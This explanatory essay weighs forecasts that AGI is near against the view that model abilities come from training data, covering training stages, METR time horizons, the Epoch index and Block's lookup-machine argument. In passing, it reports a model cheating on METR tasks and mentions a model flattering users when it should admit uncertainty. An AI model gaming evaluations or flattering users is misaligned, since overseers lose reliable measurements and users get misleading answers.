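# Extrapolating from language models to AGI, and explaining their abilities by their training data

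## How language models are trained and what counts as AGI

A language model is a program that takes some text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and as of 2026 the strongest models write software, carry out long tasks with little supervision and solve research-level problems in mathematics. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's. Many forecasters extrapolate from how fast language models have improved and conclude that AGI is only a few years away. Critics reply that the models do well largely because their training data covered the tasks, in which case their success is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it looks. The training data includes much more than text from the internet, so judging between the two sides requires knowing what it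 contains, as well as what each side means by AGI.

### The stages of training

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets their values. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly, so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the quantity to maximise is

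$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

Suppose a web page of school exercises includes this problem: a baker fills 7 boxes with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, so how many are left? The page then gives the working, 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 30 = 54. If the model gives "54" a probability of 0.2 at the last step, that token adds log 0.2, about −1.6, to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.9 would change the contribution to about −0.1, so the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make "54" more likely. The procedure doesn't check the arithmetic, so if the page had said 56, training would have made "56" more likely instead.

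This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Most companies keep their training data secret, so the best descriptions come from groups that publish everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining the team's largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data were synthetic, meaning machine-generated. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next word across so much text requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. For example, being able to subtract helps a model reliably predict the end of the baker's problem in the different forms it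 takes across pages.

Mid-training comes next. The objective is still to predict the next token, but developers now select the data to build particular skills. The term is recent and reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description (*OctoThinker*, 2025). Mid-training uses less data than pre-training, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the K2 models and 100 billion for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the sources of those 100 billion tokens, which deliberately include problems like the baker's. For one dataset, the team took the 7,500 practice problems that accompany MATH, a well-known test of competition mathematics, and generated 100 similar problems from each. They added solutions in Python and conversations explaining them. A trial run on an equal mix of this material and web text raised the model's score by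 13.2 points on MATH and by 13.9 on GSM8K, a test of school word problems much like the baker's. An older synthetic dataset, built to improve mathematics and judged by its effect on GSM8K, raised the GSM8K score by 38.2 points. These gains are relative to the model before the extra training, so some of the improvement may come from additional training of any kind.

A better-controlled comparison by the same team kept the amount of data at 100 billion tokens and varied its contents. The model averaged 27.5 on mathematics tests when the data left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning. It averaged 60.8, but did worse on general knowledge, when the data included those and left out question-answering and instruction data instead. Mid-training has since become standard for frontier models, but *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that developers have published little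 about how they build it. So an outsider who sees a closed model improve at a task usually cannot tell whether the developer had just added data for it.

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question, so developers usually fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. They then tune it on preferences. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. For the baker's problem, one answer might show the multiplication and subtraction and reach 54, while another is just "about 50". A person picks the first. A second network, the reward model, is trained on many such choices to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then adjust the language model's parameters to favour answers that score well. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a cheaper method with no human judge. They paired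 answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one and trained Olmo to favour the strong model's. Further training on the strong model's answers alone made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between good and bad answers made it better.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result. Olmo's mathematics checker compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. If the model tries the baker's problem eight times and reaches the correct answer, 54, in three of them, the average reward is 0.375. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable, because their reward is 0.625 above the average, and makes the tokens in the wrong attempts less probable, because their reward is 0.375 below it. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards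 are identical and provide nothing to learn from, so the Olmo team discards the group. This stage requires problems with reference answers, but not worked solutions. Researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or brings out ones the base model already had.

In these attempts, the model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. Users had found earlier that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and the Olmo team had put reasoning written by other models into mid-training, well before RLVR began. RLVR strengthens the habit by reinforcing whatever sequences of steps end in correct answers. Olmo's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The resulting model scored 78.1% on a 2025 American mathematics competition, while an Olmo 2 model of the same size, tuned for direct answers, had scored 0.9%. The two models were also trained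 on different data, so chain of thought cannot account for the whole difference.

The order of training stages varies between developers. The K2 Team's largest model went from mid-training to reinforcement learning in five separate domains, and was fine-tuned on demonstrations last. But the source of the learning signal does change during training, and in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI-safety researcher Abram Demski argued that this changes the limit on what a model can learn to do. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have produced a lot of data on. Tuning on human preferences raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. With automatic checking, the limit becomes what a program can test, which may be far above human performance. For all other tasks, Demski's argument has to rely on skills carrying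 over from the tasks that a program can test.

### Benchmarks and unfamiliar inputs

GSM8K and MATH are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Forecasters also use measures built from many tasks, such as the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the longest tasks a model can manage. A benchmark score is meant to represent a wider skill, so it matters only if it indicates how the model will do on problems that aren't in the test.

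The most obvious way for that to fail is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues found entire test sets in their mid-training data. Removing the copies lowered scores on some benchmarks, including two of reading comprehension. Some of that drop may reflect lost practice rather than lost answers, because the team also removed the benchmarks' legitimate training questions. On GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the score rose slightly after the clean-up. The proposed explanation is that the leaked copies were laid out differently from the test. Finding test questions in the training data is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it takes an experiment to determine how much they inflated the score.

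Even after every copy of a test question is removed from the training data, the question may closely resemble what remains. Changing the baker's 7 boxes to 9 makes the problem new only in a trivial sense, since thousands of others share its form. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the price of flour makes it depart a little from the usual pattern. If the problem is stated in an invented number system, with the rules explained in the question, very little in the training data will match it directly, although the parts of a solution are still there. Generalisation is success on inputs that differ from those in training. It comes in degrees, so a claim that a model "generalises" means little unless we know how much the test inputs differed from the training data.

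### Three definitions of AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had much the same evidence and called such declarations premature that same month.

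Some definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forecasters often narrow this to knowledge work, the kind people do at a computer, which leaves out plumbing and nursing and makes the target easier to reach. Under both versions, a system qualifies by the work it can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability.

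Another family of definitions compares a system's cognitive abilities with those of humans. The DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays that Legg helps direct, defines AGI as a system showing all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people, giving a score from 0 to 100%. The standard applies across the whole range of abilities, so strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. The 2025 paper scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Both fell short, with high marks for knowledge and severe deficits in storing long-term memories, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).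 Even within this family, definitions can differ widely in how much they require. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg separated a minimal AGI, able to do the cognitive tasks most people do, from a full AGI that could also match exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories. He expected full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years.

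*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as anything that affects the world on the scale humanity has, and does so in the same way. In Benson-Tilsen's account, "you figure out how to figure stuff out", then apply those methods widely and use the results to build powerful things. Benson-Tilsen's dialogue with Demski also distinguishes copying an idea from originating it. Benson-Tilsen argues that a child mostly works out for itself what a chair is and learns the word afterwards. An originated idea can be one that others have already had, as long as the person didn't get it ready-made from someone else.

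A single system could satisfy OpenAI's definition and fail Benson-Tilsen's. Imagine a company that takes occupations one at a time. For bookkeeping it collects records and expert demonstrations, writes thousands of practice tasks with automatic checks, and trains a model until it beats human bookkeepers. It does the same for contract law and software testing, and carries on until the model outperforms people at most paid work. Then a new kind of job appears, and the model does it badly until the company's staff assemble another dataset. By the standard of economically valuable work the company has built AGI. By Benson-Tilsen's standard it has not, because whenever somebody had to work out how to learn a job, the staff did it. (The DeepMind Institute's definition would presumably reject the system too, since learning unfamiliar things is among the brain's capabilities.)

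Some paid work is research, so a model that beat human scientists at opening up new fields would come much closer to passing both tests. But a model could do "most" work without doing research. A system that fails Benson-Tilsen's definition could also still be important. In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen allows for a fairly narrow AI that transforms the world, or endangers it, by searching for ways to manufacture things atom by atom. A forecast of mass automation and a forecast of AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense can therefore differ by decades without contradicting each other.

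### Demski's category-theory example

Clear definitions settle only part of the disagreement, as an observation by Demski in the 2025 dialogue illustrates. Demski had long conversations with a language model about category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. Demski found no flaw in the model's explanations when using it as an interactive textbook, but it made basic mistakes when asked to apply the same ideas in a slightly unfamiliar way. Demski compared it to a student who has memorised the textbook and done none of the exercises.

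The category-theory conversation shows the limits of some models of that time, but not the best ones, because Demski had not tried the experiment on models trained to reason at length. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, according to AGI Society. The conversation is therefore no longer evidence of what language models cannot do.

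It shows how two people can accept the same observation and draw different forecasts from it. Demski thought it more likely than not that a self-improving general intelligence would arrive by about 2030. Demski suggested that the model might have answered too quickly, or learned to satisfy the user when it should have admitted uncertainty, and that better training could fix either fault. The model might also have been too small. But Demski took seriously the possibility that models handle cases close to their training data and do badly beyond it. Benson-Tilsen, who thought AGI by 2030 very unlikely, held a similar view, that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data" and more training mainly supplies more of them. If that is right, a later model's success with the same questions would do little to settle the disagreement, because its developers might have added the missing exercises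 to its training data.

Demski suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether the important ingredients of intelligence are present in the training data and within reach of the training methods. Benson-Tilsen doubted that they are, because mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them. This is a strong objection to expecting a model to make discoveries through imitation alone. It is weaker against RLVR, where the model produces its own false starts and the checker separates them from the successes, but this works only on problems that someone has supplied a check for.

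## The argument that present trends lead to AGI soon

In the 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski explained the intuition behind many forecasts that AGI will arrive soon by comparing language models to students. GPT-1 (June 2018) wrote at roughly elementary-school level, GPT-2 (February 2019) like a middle-school student, GPT-3 (June 2020) like a high-school student, and GPT-4 (March 2023) like an undergraduate taking every subject at once. Claude 3 Opus, a year later, was at graduate level. If models kept improving at that pace, they would soon surpass the best people in every field, and Demski thought it would be "an odd coincidence" if progress stopped right around human level.

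Benson-Tilsen attributed the coincidence to the training data. People wrote most of it, so a model that learns from it could well reach their level and stop improving. Demski conceded that this defeats the argument as written, and based a new version on the companies' record of changing their methods. The ladder is also very rough. Demski pointed out that GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics SAT but still made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic.

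Many forecasters prefer a measure that yields a number. With one, the argument has four steps:

1. Performance on the measure has grown at a regular rate for years.
2. The growth will continue at about that rate.
3. Some level of the measure amounts to AGI, or to an AI that could build AGI.
4. At that rate, models will reach that level within a few years.

The last step is arithmetic for anyone who accepts the other three, although the date moves a good deal with the numbers one chooses.

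### METR's time horizons

The best evidence of regular growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because models seemed to fail more often from being unable to string together many actions than from lacking the skill for any single step.

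METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

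$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Suppose $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 0.6. The model then has a 35% chance on a four-hour task and an 86% chance on a 15-minute one. Its 80% horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 80%, is only 24 minutes.

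A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, which models usually finish several times faster. The horizon also averages over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown steadily, and the growth has recently sped up. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024.

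ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed this growth rate, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense, because an error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole line without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

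However, multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for an AI hardly rises with human time, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier doublings were therefore easy. GPT-5 was already well past that range in August 2025, so this effect cannot explain the growth since then.

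The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate, mainly because METR had too few long tasks. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. Only five took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert gives it as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

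METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the headline figures from The Information: models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human completion times behind the new figures are mostly estimates, since few professionals will spend weeks on a test task.

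### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons cover mostly software. The research group Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The difficulty in merging them is that 60% on an easy test means less than 60% on a hard one, and few models have taken every test. Epoch's solution is a model from educational testing, in which the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

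$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates these together from the table of known scores. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 160 and $\alpha_b = 0.1$. A model with capability 160 should score 50% on it, and a model with capability 174 should score 80%. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale, so the index can keep rising after the old one has saturated.

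Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranked GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the lead.

Lee also scored each subject separately, which shows differences that a single score can hide. Astra had a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

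In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has a true scale. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that one more point on an index, or one more doubling of a horizon, is always the same amount of capability. Models from the same years form an exponential curve if their horizons are plotted in hours and a straight line if they are plotted as the logarithm of hours, so "AI is improving exponentially" partly describes the choice of axis. A forecast can still be right, because predicting when a trend will reach a given level requires only that the trend be regular. But whether it is a forecast of AGI then depends entirely on the claim that this level is AGI.

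### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, then

$$\text{time to target}=\text{doubling time}\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

The logarithm counts the doublings still needed. Take a work week, 40 hours, as the present horizon. A work-month of 167 hours is 4.2 times as long, which is 2.06 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long, or 5.64 doublings. Doubling times of four and seven months roughly match the recent and the long-run rates. Counting from METR's update in late November 2026 gives these dates:

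| Target horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 8 months: July 2027 | 14 months: early 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 23 months: October 2028 | 40 months: March 2030 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than two and a half years apart. Raising the target from a month of work to a year delays the date by 14 months if the doubling time is four months, and by 25 months if it is seven. For the one-year target, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date by 17 months.

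An error in the present horizon matters less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human timings, as large as the typical difference between people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. How cheating is scored matters far more. The lowest and highest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are 4.6 doublings apart, which is a year and a half even at the fast rate.

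### Whether the growth will continue

The best reason to expect continued growth is that it has already continued through changes in how companies build models. Demski pointed to two changes, the tuning of models for conversation in November 2022 and the release of reasoning models in September 2024. Each added to a method whose limits were becoming visible, and Demski expected more such additions in the next four years. AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a METR study in November concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Heavy redactions make that estimate difficult for outsiders to check.

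The smoothness of the curve supports a forecast of continued growth less than it seems to. METR fits an exponential partly because it has seen no sign of growth levelling off. It also explains that the early part of a logistic curve, which does level off, looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a sensible reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means that today's measurements would look much the same whether a ceiling was two doublings away or twenty. To choose between these possibilities, a forecaster has to know what is driving the growth.

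Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, doubts that the inputs to AI can keep growing at the same rate. Companies increased the computing power used for AI partly by spending more and partly by diverting chip capacity from other uses. Neither can go on indefinitely, and new chip factories take time to build. The supply of human writing is also limited, since each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what already exists.

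Demski replies that companies that run short of data could borrow methods from the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much text as a person learns from. By changing the models' design and training on the same text repeatedly, they have matched GPT-2. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and methods that help a small model may add little to a very large one.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and writes about the field, argues that forecasters can't transfer their confidence in pretraining to RLVR, the training in which a program checks the answers. For pretraining, researchers have published curves that relate computing power to the error in predicting text, and these have held over many orders of magnitude. Patel says RLVR has no public trend that fits as well. A forecaster can answer that time horizons measure results directly, and that the record now includes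 about two years of RLVR. This is a fair answer about the past, but it doesn't show how much more computing power the next doubling will need.

*METR Time Horizons*, which supports the forecasters' view, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company can expand reinforcement learning much faster than its total spending only until that point. If the 3.6-month figure from November 2026 is right, the slowdown hadn't yet appeared.

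The faster rate may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, although there was too little early data to rule one out. Ord gives running a café as an example of work that lacks such a check. To learn it by trial and error, as models have learned mathematics, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés. Until there is a substitute for the automatic check, the seven-month doubling time, or something slower, seems the safer assumption for such work.

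### Which level would amount to AGI

Ord objects that even if the growth continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI. METR's description of the measure supports this objection, since the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and the human timings are for someone new to the project. A model with a 2,000-hour horizon could therefore do well-defined software work that would take a new contractor a working year, but most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

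METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A domain where the horizon is a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, or 40 months at the fast rate and almost six years at the slow one. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, so many of the domains that are behind would have to catch up before a system met it.

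Forecasters can use the same arithmetic to defend their argument. If the right target is a thousand times higher than they supposed, AGI comes only a few years later, which is a small correction given how important the technology would be. This defense works only if the lagging domains are following the same kind of curve.

Some forecasters think that models need to keep improving only at the skills AI research requires, because once they can do that research, they can help fix their other weaknesses, including those in the lagging domains. Demski took this argument from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by a group of forecasters. On this view, software and machine learning are the right domains to measure, and the target is whatever horizon AI research requires.

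Ord replies that AI research includes deciding which experiments are worth running, noticing important conceptual problems and inventing new designs. For its November update, METR tested something close to this by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Forecasters of automated research cannot calculate a doubling time from verbal grades on a handful of tasks, so they currently have no measured trend for the part of research that may matter most.

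Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon is much shorter for ordinary work, even within software companies. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff give to AI. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon at 80% success was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach a work-year after 12.9 doublings, in early 2031 at the fast rate or 2034 at the slow one. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which would make both dates later.

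The comparison has two problems. Naam derived the METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch index, because METR had not measured the models directly, and staff may give a model tasks that no one could complete. Neither problem obviously explains a gap of more than thirtyfold, and separate evidence supports the same conclusion. Hong tried six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

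Ord's other objection is that people keep mistaking the current benchmark for the last one. Until the twentieth century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Machines took that over, and from about 1980 software took over most symbolic algebra, without replacing mathematicians. AI can now prove hard theorems, but Ord thinks choosing good questions and inventing new branches of mathematics are higher abilities, which models have not shown. There may be one more such level of ability before AGI, or ten. The Epoch index doesn't rely on any one benchmark, since Epoch can always add harder ones, but this also means the index has no maximum score that would mark the arrival of AGI.

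### From more tasks to more novel tasks

Benson-Tilsen's objection is about what exactly has been improving. Models can do many tasks that they could not do before, and confident forecasters conclude that models will soon do truly novel ones. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies this conclusion and suggests several assumptions that forecasters might be making. They may think that models' successes have been getting steadily more novel, that models needn't be creative so long as they help human researchers build one that is, or that models are already fully creative.

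The step requires an assumption because a company could produce the same trend by building training datasets for one occupation after another. If it doubled the number of datasets every four months, the number of tasks its model can do would also double every four months, but performance on tasks outside the data might not improve at all.

Demski accepted that models in 2025 did poorly on novel tasks and needed far more data than people, and agreed that timelines would be longer if this persisted. But Demski did not think these weaknesses were fundamental. Larger models generally learn more from the same data, so the weaknesses might be largely due to the models' size. Demski also relied on the second assumption, that models with basic limitations could still speed up the research that removes those limitations.

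Forecasters can also point to time horizons in reply. METR keeps its test tasks private, and describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. A model can hardly have memorised a week of such work, so longer horizons suggest that models are getting better at handling situations as they come up. But longer horizons don't show how unfamiliar those situations are. Each repair might closely resemble thousands in the training data, and the difficulty might be in doing forty in a row without losing track. To infer that models can handle more novel tasks because they can handle longer ones, a forecaster therefore needs a way to measure how much a task differs from what the model was trained on.

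## What it means for an ability to come from the training data

Critics who attribute a model's success to its training data can mean anything from that the data contained the answer to that someone could have worked the answer out from the data. The November 2025 essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that a model has not generalised if it can do more things only because its developers trained it on more things. A model generalises when it does something its training data doesn't cover, but it is often unclear what the data covers. For example, data that includes the baker's problem with 7 boxes may or may not cover the same problem with 9.

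### A scale of seven steps

A model might calculate 4,738 × 2,956 with a lot of help from its training data or with very little. The same is true of writing a function that sorts a list of customers by age.

| Step | What the data contains for the multiplication | What the data contains for the sorting function |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim answer | "4,738 × 2,956 = 14,005,528" | The exact function |
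| Near-duplicate | The same product with the factors swapped | The same function with other variable names |
| Same procedure, other values | Long multiplications of other numbers | Functions that sort products by price |
| New combination of covered parts | Times tables, multiplying by 10 or 100, and long addition, but never together | Comparing two ages, swapping two items, and repeating a step until nothing changes, but never together |
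| Deductive closure | Only the definitions of the digits, addition and multiplication | Only the programming language's manual |
| Inductive closure | Solved examples with an unexplained symbol, such as 3 ◇ 4 = 12 | Lists before and after an unnamed function has run on them |
| New concept | Counting and addition, but no idea of multiplication | Programs that never put anything in order |

The question is the same in every row, so nobody can place a success on this scale from the question alone. One model could have memorized the answer to a multiplication that another solves by inventing a method.

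Verbatim answers and near-duplicates in the training data can't account for everything a model can do. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, so there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of them to multiply. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 × 10¹³. Even if every token were a different solved product, the data would cover only about one pair in five million. So a model that multiplies random ten-digit numbers correctly nearly every time, without a calculator, cannot be looking the answers up.

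Near-duplicates in the training data hardly help. Each pair has about 180 neighbours that differ from it by one digit, and counting those as covered would raise the share of pairs covered to about one in 30,000. A model that had seen a neighbour would still have to calculate how much the different digit changes the product.

The counting argument has limits. A benchmark of a few hundred fixed questions is small enough to memorise, so contamination remains a serious worry. A model that multiplies ten-digit numbers may also lack the general rule, because it could have learned a procedure that works up to twelve digits and fails at twenty.

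### Deduction, induction and new concepts

The terms for the harder steps come from Demski's dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. A deductive closure is every conclusion that one can reach by combining what people already know. Demski credits the idea to TJ, who attended a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen. A model might approach the deductive closure by memorising human knowledge and combining the pieces in its chain of thought. Demski thinks such a model would answer questions of expertise better than any human expert, and could be dangerous even without the creativity that Benson-Tilsen finds missing.

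The deductive closure of the training data is enormous. Perfect play in chess follows from the rules, and every provable theorem follows from its axioms, but people who know the rules and axioms don't know most of what follows from them. Knowing that an answer is in the closure doesn't tell us how many steps lead to it or how anyone would find them. A critic who says that a new proof was "in the data" in this sense leaves out most of the work of finding it.

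Demski's inductive closure adds everything one can infer from examples, then everything that follows from those inferences, and so on. The idea comes from an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained a language model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed Python function. The model could sometimes write the function's code, which was not in the training data.

However, examples alone don't determine what belongs to an inductive closure. Suppose a function turns 1 into 2, 2 into 4 and 3 into 8. Both $2^n$ and $n^2-n+2$ fit, but for 4 they give 16 and 14. Any learner has to prefer some rules to others, and it can only consider rules it has the concepts to express.

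Benson-Tilsen's reply to Demski depends on this last point. A model that has read a lot of Python already has the elements of the function, so the experiment shows it attaching a name to them. Benson-Tilsen thinks a child who works out what a chair is does something harder, because the child starts without the concept. Demski answers that models already have a little of this ability and that it will probably improve as they get larger. The experiment can't settle this, because it tested whether a model could find a rule, not whether it could form the concepts needed to state one.

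### Behaviour and the process behind it

A correct answer looks the same whichever step it came from. Philosophers have long argued about whether the process behind an answer matters, and Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) used a thought experiment to argue that it does. Block was arguing against the view, inspired by the Turing test, that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

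Block imagines a very large team that lists every conversation people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's lines are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the conversations that begin with it and types the next line. When the person answers, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of the pun.

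This argument allows that people could build an intelligent machine. Block says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents did much to produce it. The conversation machine has no intelligence of its own because its programmers thought of every reply in advance, so all of its abilities are at the verbatim step. A model that has learned long multiplication from other people's examples differs because nobody worked out its particular answers beforehand.

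Block also considers whether such a machine could exist. On a rough estimate there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block's argument against a definition of intelligence requires only that the machine be logically possible, but the size of the table matters for language models. No computer could hold it, so a model that converses sensibly on any subject must be using a method that needs less storage, though not necessarily an impressive one. Block suggests that a machine with a modest store of conversations and some tricks might do as well as most people, because people get bored and misread things.

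Other philosophers reject Block's conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that if the machine lacks intelligence, its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its internal process. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends the view that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs. On such views, even a huge set of spreadsheets that looked up the right movement for every pattern of sensation would have a mind.

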